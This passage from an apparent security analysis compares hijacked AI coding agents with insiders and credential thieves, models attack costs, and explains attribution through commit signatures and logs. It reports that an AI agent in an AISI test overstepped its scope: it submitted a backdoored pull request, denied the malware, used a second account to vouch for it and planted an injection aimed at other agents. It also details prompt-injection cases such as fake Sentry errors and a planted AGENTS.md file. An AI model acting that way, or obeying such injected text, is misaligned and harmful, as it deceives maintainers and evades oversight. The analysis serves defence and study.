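| Being removed | Loses their accounts; the team may miss some of their past changes | Loses the token; the team may miss newer ones | Loses the text and perhaps an account; can post again; an implant may survive |

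### What follows from the differences

The hijacker can attack without logging in to an account that the project trusts. Someone who searches the login records for an intruder may find only the agent, doing what it has permission to do.

A hijacker gives up most of the control that a credential thief has. A thief can see an error message and try something else, but a hijacker usually sees only what the agent posts in public, unless the injected text gets the agent to send information to a server the hijacker controls. Hijackers can compensate with more attempts or better rehearsal, and how easily they can do that affects how far the attack scales.

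The agent's tools and session also limit what an attacker can do. A hijacked bot that can only label issues can do little more than mislabel them. An attacker who hijacks an agent with command-line access on a developer's laptop may be able to do almost as much as a credential thief could.

After a suspected insider attack, investigators can look for debts, a grudge or contact with a competitor. A hijacked agent has no such motive; the motive belongs to an outside attacker who may never have dealt with the team. The agent's past conduct is also of little help to investigators, because it may have written a thousand harmless patches only because none of the issues it read contained an instruction that could hijack it.

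### The unwitting insider

An unwitting insider is a person with authorised access who causes harm without meaning to, for example because somebody deceived them. The CERT Division, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, studied such cases in *Unintentional Insider Threats: A Foundational Study* (2013). It sorted them into accidental disclosure, careless disposal of paper records, loss of portable equipment, and intrusions in which an outsider deceives someone into running malicious software or giving away access.

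That last group is much like a hijacked agent. In both cases, an outsider who lacks access finds someone or something that has it and supplies a false reason to use it. The preparation is similar too. CERT's follow-up study of social engineering, the manipulation of people into breaking security, describes attackers who research their targets before approaching them and may use what one victim reveals to deceive the next. Eykholt and colleagues misled IBM's bug-fixing assistant with invented error messages, much as a fraudster misleads an employee into paying a false invoice.

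The comparison also shows what is wrong with the habit of blaming whoever made the mistake. CERT looked at working conditions, such as heavy workloads and poor security practices, as well as individual lapses. For an agent, the equivalent question is why the team let it read strangers' text while it held a valuable access token.

A deceived employee often does one small thing, such as typing a password into a fake login page. The outsider then logs in and does the rest as a credential thief. A hijacked agent can do the whole job itself, from finding the file to opening the pull request.

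People also remember past attacks, so an employee who fell for a false invoice last month will probably check the next one more carefully and may warn colleagues. Many agents start each session with no record of the last, so a text that worked yesterday may work again today. Giving an agent lasting memory helps only if that memory is accurate, and Matsuoka's implants are a way to corrupt it.

An employee may also become suspicious for reasons no written rule covers, such as a request that came at an odd hour or in a style the director never uses. Models can refuse suspicious instructions, and many do, but an agent that receives a stranger's issue as text has few of these clues and may have no way to call the supposed sender.

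The greatest difference is that a model has copies. An attacker can practise on the same model a project uses, often for the price of an ordinary subscription, which they can't do with an accountant they plan to deceive. They can then send the text that worked to every project that runs the model. Success isn't certain, because a model's answers vary from run to run and each project gives it different instructions and tools. Copying also helps defenders, because a vendor that trains a model to resist a trick can protect all its users with one update, while a company has no equivalent way to retrain its whole staff.

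The unwitting insider is still the closest human parallel to a hijacked agent, because in both cases the hostile purpose comes from an outsider. The comparison helps explain how the deception works and who set up the conditions for it, but it is a poor guide to how often the same deception will succeed or how much the outsider must do afterwards.

### When malware starts the agent

The malicious Nx releases ran a script when a developer installed them. The script searched for tokens, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It also checked for command-line agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. If it found one, it started the agent with approval requests turned off and told it to look for files likely to hold secrets. The script then posted what it had collected to public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts.

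The attackers hijacked these agents in a loose sense, since the agents followed an outsider's instructions with a developer's authority. But the script was already running with the developer's permissions and could have opened the same files without the agents. Under the formal definition in *Proof-of-Continuity*, the attack does not meet the first condition for a confused deputy, because the attackers already had the privilege that the agents used.

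The attackers gained a flexible search tool that they didn't have to write. Screening issues and web pages for injected text would have made no difference, because the instructions came from a program on the developer's own machine. The case belongs with malware and stolen credentials, even though an agent took part.

### When the agent misbehaves without an attacker

In July 2026 an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project, although no outsider had told it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking ability of the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the task as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access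 and disabled the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

In the most serious run, the agent searched the internet for anything related to the exercise. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), it found a repository whose name matched a keyword from the exercise and wrongly concluded that a backdoor there would reach a machine in the simulated network. It opened a pull request that combined a working bug fix with hidden malicious code. When a bystander warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it, rewrote the branch's history and used a second account to vouch for the change. The maintainer closed the request. The effort lasted 34 hours.

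AISI's *Incident Report* states that nobody told the agent to deceive people, but that nobody told it to avoid social engineering or using the open internet against others either. In some runs AISI had misconfigured the prompt, so the task seemed to have no solution within its scope. The misconfiguration cannot fully explain the agent's misbehavior, because it also occurred in runs with the correct instructions. A reader's comment on Bruce Schneier's security blog quotes a line from the published prompt telling the agent not to give up and to try different methods.

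Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, concluded from the prompt that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking them. An experiment by AISI researchers only partly supports this conclusion. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, resumed the task from just before the attack, using a simulated internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 samples. The explicit prohibition greatly reduced the attacks, but a missing rule cannot explain the three that continued.

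This conduct is closer to a malicious insider's than to a hijacked agent's. AISI gave the agent its internet access, and the agent misused it to carry out its own plan. It could watch the maintainer's responses and change its approach, while a hijacker who has posted one issue generally can't. There was also no hostile text for a filter to catch. Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, so strong resistance to injected instructions did not prevent it from attacking on its own.

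A malicious insider, though, misuses access knowingly, and it is hard to tell what the model knew. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the model judged that GitHub was probably real, but the model still treated the developers as part of the exercise. In the later experiments, it often attacked in situations where it said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the assigned task. An insider's usual motives, such as money or revenge, don't apply.

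An investigator can read such a model's reasoning, but that reasoning may be misleading. Anthropic examined a separate incident in which Mythos 5, during another company's test, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the attack, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

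Other models can behave this way too. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, and six tried at least once to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. The newer model more often suspected that it was taking an alignment test, so its behaviour may not have improved as much outside the test.

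The agent was an insider only at AISI. To the open-source project, it was an outsider with invented identities and no special permissions, and the maintainer could treat its pull request like any other stranger's. The agent also planted a prompt injection in an issue, aimed at coding agents that might handle the project's bug reports. Any coding agent that obeyed it would have been hijacked by another agent.

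## What each kind of attack costs and how far it scales

Once a hijacker has a text that works on one project's agent, sending it to a thousand more projects takes little extra work. An insider has to earn a position in each project separately, and a credential thief needs a working password or token for each. Hijacking therefore seems to take the least work per attempt, but many attempts fail because many projects don't run an agent that reads strangers' text, many agents ignore the instructions in it, and reviewers reject some of what the remaining agents produce.

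### A formula for the cost of a compromise

Let F be the fixed cost of preparing an attack, including writing the text and rehearsing it, and let c be the cost of delivering it to one target. Of N targets, a share v run a susceptible agent, meaning one that reads outsiders' text and has permissions worth misusing. The injection works on a share p of those agents, and a share r of the resulting changes survive review. Then:

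- expected compromises = N × v × p × r
- cost per compromise = (F + cN) / (N × v × p × r)

In an invented example, an attacker spends $2,000 on preparation and 10 cents on each of 10,000 targets. If v is 2%, 200 projects run a susceptible agent. If p is 5%, ten of those agents follow the attacker's instructions, and if r is 10%, one malicious change gets through. The attacker therefore gets an average of one compromise for $3,000, but about 37% of such campaigns would produce none, even if every target's outcome were independent of the others.

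The table changes one figure at a time. All of its numbers are invented too.

| Change to the example | Expected compromises | Total cost | Cost per compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| F rises to $20,000 | 1 | $21,000 | $21,000 |
| c rises to $1 | 1 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| N falls to 1,000 | 0.1 | $2,100 | $21,000 |
| N rises to 100,000 | 10 | $12,000 | $1,200 |
| v rises to 4% | 2 | $3,000 | $1,500 |
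| p falls to 0.5% | 0.1 | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| r rises to 100% | 10 | $3,000 | $300 |

The preparation cost, F, matters a great deal in a small campaign, but its effect nearly disappears as N grows and the cost per compromise approaches c / (v × p × r), which is $1,000 here. A code host can raise c by making it harder to open accounts or post in bulk. In a large campaign, this hurts the attacker more than any measure that raises F.

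Halving any of the shares v, p or r doubles the attacker's cost. If a project's reviewers start catching nine in ten of the bad changes they used to miss, the project gains as much as it would from a model that is ten times harder to fool, though r also depends on how much the reviewers have to read. An attacker who only wants a secret doesn't need to get anything through review, so r is 100% and the cost in the example falls to $300.

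An attacker can also search GitHub for workflow files that mention an agent, as Isbarov and colleagues did, and skip projects that don't have one. With a list of the 200 susceptible projects, the attacker in the example would spend $2,020 in all. The saving is modest because most of the money went on preparation. The bigger advantage is that 200 strange issues attract less attention than 10,000.

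The formula may overstate the cost of hijacking because it multiplies averages, which assumes that projects whose agents obey the attacker are no more likely than others to skip review. Suppose instead that in 20 of the 200 projects, half of the agents obey and nobody reviews what they produce. In the other 180, no agent obeys and all output is reviewed. The averages are still 5% for obeying and 10% for skipping review, but the attacker gets ten compromises where the formula predicts one.

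### Repeated attempts and copies of the same model

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a 1% success rate, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. A rate that looks negligible for a single attempt can be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying.

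Each attempt also costs money. If p is 1% and the other invented figures stay the same, one attempt per target costs $15,000 per compromise. Making a hundred attempts on each of the 10,000 targets lowers that to about $8,000, and making them on only the 200 projects with a susceptible agent lowers it to about $315. In practice, a maintainer would probably block an account long before its hundredth strange issue, so hijackers have good reason to make most of their attempts in private, on their own copy of the agent.

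Real attempts aren't independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an older Anthropic model's results on a prompt injection benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. They were probably lower because the average covers very different scenarios. In some, an attack succeeds within a few tries, and in others it fails however many times the attacker tries.

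Outcomes are also correlated across projects, because many projects run copies of one model. In the earlier example of 200 agents, attacks succeed 5% of the time on average. At one extreme, the agents respond independently, and any given text works on about ten of them. At the other extreme, one text in 20 works on every agent and the rest work on none. An attacker who sends an untested text then gets 20 compromises one time in 20 and none otherwise, which still averages one per campaign.

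But the attacker can test the text first. If each draft costs $100 to write and try out, and finding one that works takes 20 drafts on average, the search uses up the $2,000 for preparation. The attacker sends only the working draft, all 200 agents obey it, and 20 changes survive review. Each compromise now costs $150, a twentieth of the original figure, although only the similarity of the agents has changed.

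No real set of agents is that uniform, and similarity can also hurt the attacker. If the vendor trains the model to resist the attacker's text, or a service that carries the text starts to block it, the text may stop working everywhere in the same week, and the attacker has to prepare a new one.

### How often injections succeed

The best public evidence on p comes from system cards, the reports AI companies publish on the testing of new models. Most of the figures here are Anthropic's, so they are a poor guide to agents running on other companies' models. When Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was new, The Decoder reported attack rates of up to 92% for competing models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

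Results for Anthropic's 2026 models come from VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6, Digital Applied (2026) for Claude Fable 5, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* for Claude Opus 5. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text after each failure.

| Model and test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
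| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8, coding, adaptive attack | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Fable 5, coding, adaptive attack | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
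| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5, browsing the web | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

An attack's chance of success depends more on the setting than on almost anything else. Every attack on Opus 4.6 failed when the model was writing code, but most succeeded when it was operating a computer through its screen. Coding agents are therefore among the safer ones, at least while they only work with code. A coding agent that also uses a browser or desktop takes on some of the higher risk.

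Comparing rows from different tests is less useful. Opus 4.8 did worse at coding than the older Opus 4.6, which may only mean that the later test was harder. The 0.41% for Fable 5 is ambiguous. If it is the chance of success per attempt, and attempts are independent, at least one of 200 would succeed 56% of the time. If it is the share of attacks that had succeeded after 200 attempts, the model is very hard to hijack this way. Opus 5 may still be vulnerable despite its 0%, since a true rate of 2% would produce no successes in 129 random scenarios about 7% of the time.

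If the coding figures are used as the chance that a single message succeeds, and everything else stays as in the invented example, the cost model gives about $7,200 per compromise against Opus 4.8 and about $36,600 against Fable 5. The attack becomes about five times as expensive, even though the improvement looks tiny in a system card.

The trend continues in the newest results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the document. Anthropic ran its coding and computer-use tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. In the same tests, Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Such refusals matter less to a hijacker than to a thief who takes over a developer's account and gives the agent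 orders directly, as the malicious Nx releases did.

The small models that suit routine jobs such as sorting new issues have improved too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attacks in coding and computer use. Anthropic ran those attacks with and without its probes, which look for injections. Haiku 5.5 still did worse than Anthropic's larger models on Gray Swan's benchmark, mainly when it operated a graphical screen.

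Haiku 5.5 also costs 90% less per token than its predecessor for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Lower prices can help an attacker by making rehearsal cheaper, which lowers F, and by letting more projects afford to run an agent on every new issue, which raises v. A safer model could therefore increase the number of targets if it is also cheaper.

### Fake error reports

In June 2026, Tenet Security, which sells security for AI agents, reported a far higher success rate for an attack it calls agentjacking. The attack uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. A website that uses Sentry contains a public key so that visitors' browsers can report errors, and anyone who finds the key can send a report. Developers can connect a coding agent to Sentry and ask it to fix the outstanding errors. Tenet sent fake errors containing text that looked like Sentry's own advice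 on fixing them. Agents that followed the advice ran a program Tenet had chosen, with the developer's permissions.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports that the company used only Sentry's public interfaces to find 2,388 exposed organisations, and that more than 100 agents acted on the fake errors in controlled testing. Tenet also confirmed that agents ran the code at organisations ranging from independent developers to a Fortune 500 company. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, the program in the demonstration was a package that Tenet controlled. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports an 85% success rate across the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

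These accounts differ on what the hundred were. Tenet's summary refers to agents in controlled testing, Muncaster refers to real-world targets, and Hackread's heading refers to companies whose agents ran the test code. The difference matters because a researcher's test setup may have fewer restrictions than a company's. Tenet also has a commercial interest in the result.

The 2,388 organisations correspond to N in the cost model, but the count is little help in estimating v. Each had a key that accepted reports, but these keys are public by design, and an organisation is at risk only if a developer there has connected an agent to Sentry and asks it to deal with the errors. If that were true of 2% of them (again an invented figure), about 48 organisations would be susceptible, and an 85% success rate would produce about 41 compromises. No reviewer would have a chance to stop the attack, because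 the program runs on the developer's machine as soon as the agent starts it. With the earlier figures for F and c, each compromise would cost about $55.

One kind of injection succeeds 85% of the time, while system cards report rates near zero. Differences in models and settings may explain part of the gap, but the injected instructions also differ. An instruction to send somebody's password to a stranger has nothing to do with the developer's request, and a model can learn to treat it as suspicious. Running a suggested fix is a normal way to respond to an error, and the developer has asked for the errors to be fixed. Eykholt and colleagues exploited the same weakness when they invented errors for IBM's bug-fixing assistant. Muncaster reports that agents ran Tenet's code even after instructions to ignore untrusted data, which fits this explanation, because the agents may not have recognised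 the error as untrusted. The value of p therefore depends on both the model and the story used in the injection, so a low rate on one benchmark doesn't carry over to every other story.

After Tenet disclosed the problem on June 3, Sentry added a filter across its whole service for one specific string of text, according to VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code*. Any attacker relying on that string lost every target at once. Rewording the text would presumably get past the filter, so its main effect is to make attackers redo some of their preparation.

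### hackerbot-claw

In late February and early March 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw attacked several well-known projects on GitHub. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) gives the fullest account of the attacks. Sharma co-founded StepSecurity, which sells protection for CI workflows.

The account used a catalogue of 47 known patterns to search public repositories for workflow flaws. It opened at least a dozen pull requests against seven projects, including some from Microsoft and DataDog. In six of the seven, it tried to make ordinary software run the attacker's commands, which did not require manipulating a model. Some workflows ran code from a stranger's pull request with the project's own permissions. Others inserted a branch or file name into a command, so the runner could execute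 a command contained in the name.

The worst damage was at Trivy, a widely used software vulnerability scanner. The attacker stole an access token from a workflow and was pushing changes directly to the repository 19 minutes later. Someone then used the token to make the repository private, delete years of releases and publish a suspicious add-on for a code editor. At awesome-go, a popular directory of software written in Go, the attacker made six attempts over 18 hours. The first four failed for technical reasons, but the fifth worked, and the sixth sent the project's job token to an outside server.

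The number of successes is uncertain. Sharma's post variously gives at least four, at least six and five of the seven targets, and InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* also gives five. Sharma's list of results partly explains the difference. Three attacks clearly succeeded, at Trivy, awesome-go and a cloud project called Akri. At Microsoft and DataDog, Sharma infers success from signs such as a step that took minutes when it should have taken milliseconds. At RustPython, the runner began to execute the attacker's command but stopped at an encoding error. The total is five without RustPython and six with it, but InfoQ includes RustPython in its five.

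The seventh project, Ambient Code's platform, used an agent to review pull requests, and here the attacker did try prompt injection. The first pull request replaced the project's instruction file with one that told the agent to alter the README, commit the change and post a false approval. The second presented similar instructions as the project's review policy. The agent, Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified both as attacks, refused to follow the instructions and warned the maintainers not to merge.

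The workflow's permissions protected the project as well as the agent's refusal did. The agent could read pull requests and post comments but not change files, so even if the injection had worked, it could have posted the false approval but not made the commit. The second review took 89 seconds and cost the project 39 cents. A hijacker doesn't have to pay for the agent's work, which is one reason c can be so low.

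Two attempts on one project are far too few to estimate p. The campaign is better evidence about the alternative to hijacking an agent, which is exploiting a flawed workflow directly. Such a workflow runs every correctly written command, even after failed attempts, and nobody has to merge anything. The attacker can also read the error message and correct the command, as happened at awesome-go. Both p and r can therefore be close to 100%, so the attack takes little effort even if only a small share of projects have the flaw. That share can't be estimated from the campaign's success rate, because the account picked targets that looked vulnerable.

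*Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory for the Open Source Security Foundation, blames familiar mistakes, such as running strangers' code with high privileges and failing to check who started a workflow. The Ambient Code workflow had some of the same faults. Any GitHub user could start it, and it ran with the project's permissions on files from that user's copy of the repository. The attacker could give the agent a false instruction file only because of those settings, so correcting them prevents both the ordinary attack and this kind of injection.

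Easier routes may also help explain why Nakibly and Babo found so few hidden attacks on agents. An attacker with an automatic scanner and a list of flawed workflows has little reason to spend time trying to manipulate a model.

### Buying a login or recruiting an insider

At Trivy and awesome-go, the attacker got a token by exploiting a workflow. Other thieves buy stolen logins, and the same kind of arithmetic gives the price below which buying one is cheaper than hijacking an agent. Let s be the price of a login, q the share of purchased logins that still work and get past any second check, L the amount the thief spends exploring each working account and writing the change, and r the share of changes that survive review. The cost per compromise is then (s/q + L) / r.

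Suppose, again with invented figures, that q is 10%, L is $500 and r is 50%, because reviewers know the developer whose account the thief is using. Theft then costs the same as the $3,000 hijacking if a login costs $100, and less if the login is cheaper. If the success rate of injection falls to the 0.41% reported for Fable 5, hijacking becomes so expensive that theft would cost the same only if a login cost almost $1,800. Better resistance to injection may therefore send some attackers back to stolen credentials.

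Theft benefits less from scale than hijacking does, because the second login costs as much as the first and somebody has to explore each account. But L is mostly labour, and hackerbot-claw suggests that software can now do much of it. If an agent can explore an account for a few dollars, a thief with a thousand logins has some of the reach that a hijacker gets by copying a text.

In May 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported that exploited vulnerabilities had overtaken credentials as the most common way attackers got in, according to Verizon's annual study of data breaches. The ranking covers breaches of all kinds, so it doesn't show how often attackers use either method against code repositories. It is consistent, though, with the hackerbot-claw campaign, in which the attacker exploited flaws first and stole tokens afterwards.

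Recruiting insiders has almost no economies of scale. If a bribe costs a hypothetical $50,000 and half of the insiders' changes survive review, each successful compromise costs $100,000 on average, and ten cost ten times as much. Anyone the attacker approaches might also report it to their employer. An attacker can instead become an insider, as Jia Tan did, but two years of work at a hypothetical $60,000 a year costs $120,000 for one project, and the attacker may never become a maintainer.

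Such a sum can still be worth paying, because the model assigns every compromise the same value when some are clearly worth more than others. One backdoor in XZ Utils could be worth more than a thousand in small projects that nobody else depends on.

The ranking can reverse when the attacker wants one particular project. Hijacking is cheap in the first example because any of the 10,000 targets will do. Against a single target that runs a susceptible agent, with p and r still at 5% and 10%, a $2,000 text has a 1 in 200 chance of success. Each compromise therefore costs $400,000 on average, four times as much as the bribed insider. If the attacker can copy the project's setup closely enough to know beforehand that the text will work, the cost drops to $20,000, or to $2,000 if the aim is only to steal a secret. For a valuable target, the cost of hijacking depends heavily on how well an outsider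 can reproduce the agent's instructions and tools.

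## Tracing a malicious change back to whoever caused it

The costs above don't include the attacker's risk of getting caught. That risk depends partly on attribution, which means establishing which party caused an action rather than which account performed it. The project also needs attribution, because a team that blames the wrong party may close the wrong account and leave the attacker free to try again.

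### Four questions about one change

Suppose an entry in GitHub's logs shows that Copilot opened a pull request in a session that a developer named Dana started. It would be easy to take this as a complete account of who caused the change. An investigator needs answers to four questions:

1. Which account acted?
2. Which program acted?
3. Who asked for the task?
4. Whose text determined what the program did?

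The entry identifies the account, the program and Dana. It contains nothing about a stranger's comment that Copilot may have read while it worked.

When the attacker is an insider, the investigation usually leads to one person, who used their own account and decided what to write. With stolen credentials, the investigator has to separate the thief's activity from the victim's. The entries in GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* can include the token and client software behind an action, which helps. With a hijacked agent, somebody on the team may have asked for the task, so an investigator can correctly identify the account, the program and the person who asked without finding the attacker.

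### Names on a commit

Git, the version-control software underneath GitHub, stores the names of each commit's author, who wrote the change, and committer, who added it to the project's history. Git takes both names from settings on the machine where the commit is made and doesn't check them.

In June 2025 a developer who blogs as safnet (2025) copied Copilot's details into the author field of a commit that Copilot had not made, and on GitHub the commit looked like Copilot's work. It lacked the "Verified" badge that GitHub gives to signed commits, but Copilot could not sign its commits at the time, so the missing badge would not have exposed the forgery. The developer's organisation normally required signed commits, and had to drop that rule for the repository before it could accept Copilot's pull request.

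Copilot's cloud agent now signs every commit, according to GitHub's April announcement, *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), so a recent commit in the agent's name without a verified signature should raise suspicion. Since March, its commit messages have included a link to the session log as well as the co-author line. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes the link as permanent. If a commit is unsigned, anyone could have typed the co-author line and the link.

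An agent on a laptop leaves less evidence of this kind. It normally commits under the developer's name, and a laptop set to sign commits automatically will sign the agent's commits with the developer's key. Unless the agent adds a line naming itself, nothing in the commit distinguishes its work from the developer's.

### What a valid signature proves

A signature scheme uses a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key. For a commit with contents m:

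- signature = Sign(private key, m)
- Verify(public key, m, signature) = valid or invalid

The signed contents of a commit include the state of the project's files, a reference to the previous commit, the author and committer fields, and the message. If anybody changes one of these, the old signature no longer matches. A valid signature therefore shows that someone or something able to use the private key signed exactly those contents.

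Neither calculation uses the signer's reasons for signing. GitHub claims only that the signature gives confidence that the agent made the commit and that nobody has tampered with it since. A hijacked agent signs a malicious commit in the usual way, and both things are true of that commit.

An insider's signature is valid too. A thief who has only a password or access token may not be able to produce one, unless they make the change through a service that signs for the account. Requiring signatures is therefore more useful against thieves than against insiders or hijackers.

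### Logs and transcripts

Companies on GitHub's enterprise plan have an audit log that covers agents. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists four key fields: the action, whether an agent performed it, the agent's session number, and the user who initiated it. None identifies the text the agent read.

Only enterprise owners can open GitHub's enterprise audit log. It goes back 180 days, but it keeps Git events, such as pushes to a repository, for only seven days, according to GitHub's *Accessing the audit log for your enterprise*. A company that discovers a backdoor two weeks after it was pushed will need to have saved those entries elsewhere.

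Cantina's *Can your security platform show who the agent was acting on behalf of?* reports that the log also leaves out prompts that a user sends to Copilot locally. Cantina, which sells security software, adds that the trail often loses detail when an agent moves between tools. A session number may disappear, or several people may share a service account, so the next system's log doesn't show whose task it was.

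For an agent in a CI workflow, the CI log may be the main evidence. It records the event that started the job and whatever the agent's software printed. If an issue opened by a stranger started the job automatically, that event identifies the stranger's account.

An agent's transcript is the best evidence of what it read. Copilot's session logs show its reasoning and the tools it used. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, users can archive the cloud agent's sessions but not delete them. They can delete local sessions.

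Some histories keep only part of a session. Visual Studio Code's *Query session history with chronicle* describes one that stores up to 1,000 characters of each user message and 5,000 of each reply, along with file paths and the numbers of issues and pull requests. An investigator could learn from it that the agent had looked at issue 214, but not necessarily what the issue contained that day.

Larger customers can keep more. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced in July that enterprises with centrally managed accounts could export prompts, responses and tool calls from Copilot on the web, at the command line and in code editors. Each exported record contains the body of a request or response, up to one megabyte. Since the model's input arrives in these requests, the records may well include the stranger's text as the agent received it. But the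 company has to switch the export on, and it can request past records only from the previous 48 hours. If nobody notices an attack until the following week, the records of it are lost unless the company was already saving the stream.

| Record | What it can answer | Who can alter it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author and committer fields | Who supposedly wrote and added the change | Whoever makes the commit | As long as the project's history |
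| Signature | Which key signed the commit | Nobody can change the commit and keep the signature valid without the key | As long as the commit |
| Copilot's co-author line | Who started the task | Whoever writes the message, until the signature fixes it | As long as the commit |
| Enterprise audit log | Which account and program acted, and for whom | GitHub maintains it | 180 days; seven for Git events |
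| CI log | What started the job and what it printed | People with write access can delete it | A limited period that the project can adjust |
| Copilot cloud session | What the agent was asked, and which tools it used | Users can archive it but not delete it | GitHub calls the link permanent |
| Local agent session | Much the same, sometimes shortened | The developer can delete it | Until somebody deletes it |
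| Issue or comment | What the outsider wrote | Its author can edit it | Until somebody edits or removes it |

### Working back from a bad commit

In an invented case, a user tells the maintainers of a library that the latest release sends data to an unfamiliar server. Git can show which commit last changed a given line, so the maintainers soon find the responsible commit. Copilot is the author and Dana is the co-author, and the commit has a "Verified" badge, so they can rule out a forgery like safnet's.

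The commit message links to the session log. Dana had assigned Copilot an issue about slow uploads. Copilot read the issue, six comments, four source files and a web page, then rewrote the upload code. Dana remembers assigning the issue and approving the result.

Next, the maintainers search for the server's address in everything Copilot read. They find it in one comment, which recommends the server as a faster relay for uploads. The account that posted the comment was created two days earlier and has done nothing else on GitHub.

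The maintainers can now answer all four questions. Copilot's account acted, the program was Copilot's cloud agent, Dana asked for the task, and the commenter's text determined which server the code contacts. They can be fairly sure of the last answer because Copilot is unlikely to have come up with the server's address on its own. If the comment had described a bug that didn't exist, and Copilot had weakened a security check to fix it, the maintainers would have had more trouble telling whether the comment had influenced the change or the model had made an ordinary mistake.

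The attacker could have made all this harder by editing the comment after Copilot read it. Anyone who can read a repository can see a comment's earlier versions, but the comment's author can delete sensitive information from that history, according to GitHub's *Tracking changes in a comment*. GitHub's *Viewing a comment's edit history details* says the history still shows who made the edit and when, but not its content. Unless the transcript contained the original text, the maintainers would know only that a suspicious account had edited the comment soon after the session.

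The account may not identify the attacker. GitHub may know the email address and network connection behind it, but the project doesn't, and a careful attacker will have hidden both. If the attacker posted from a stolen account, its details will point to the account's owner, who is another victim.

If Dana had instead used an agent on her laptop and deleted the session, the malicious commit would have her name on it and perhaps her signature, and nothing would show that she hadn't written it. She would look like a malicious insider to her colleagues.

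Dana could also post the comment herself from a throwaway account, assign the issue to Copilot and approve the result. The commit, the audit log and the transcript would look the same as if a stranger had deceived her agent. To tell the two cases apart, investigators would need evidence from outside the project's records, such as a network address used by both Dana's account and the commenter's.

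### A file that nobody could trace

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes an October 2026 investigation that found the instruction behind an attempted malicious install but not who had put it there. The company, which sells monitoring for AI agents, said its software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing function-color, an npm package already known to be malicious. Its researchers traced the instruction to a file named AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, loads files with that name as instructions when it starts in the folder that contains them. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, and "nobody knew how it got there".

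Forever's explanation is that a web page can save a file to Downloads without a click and choose its name, and the company built a page that did this. But Marc David (2026) points out in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the demonstration doesn't show that a real attacker used this route against the customer. He also cites a test by the news site BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but displayed a notification, while Brave asked first. If the file came from the web and the browser's history survived, the history might identify the site.

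The package does little to identify who wrote the file. It belongs to a known malware campaign, but anyone can name a public package in a text file. According to Marc David, the campaign delivers malware to Windows systems, yet the file used a macOS program to start the installation. The writer may have used someone else's package or made a mistake.

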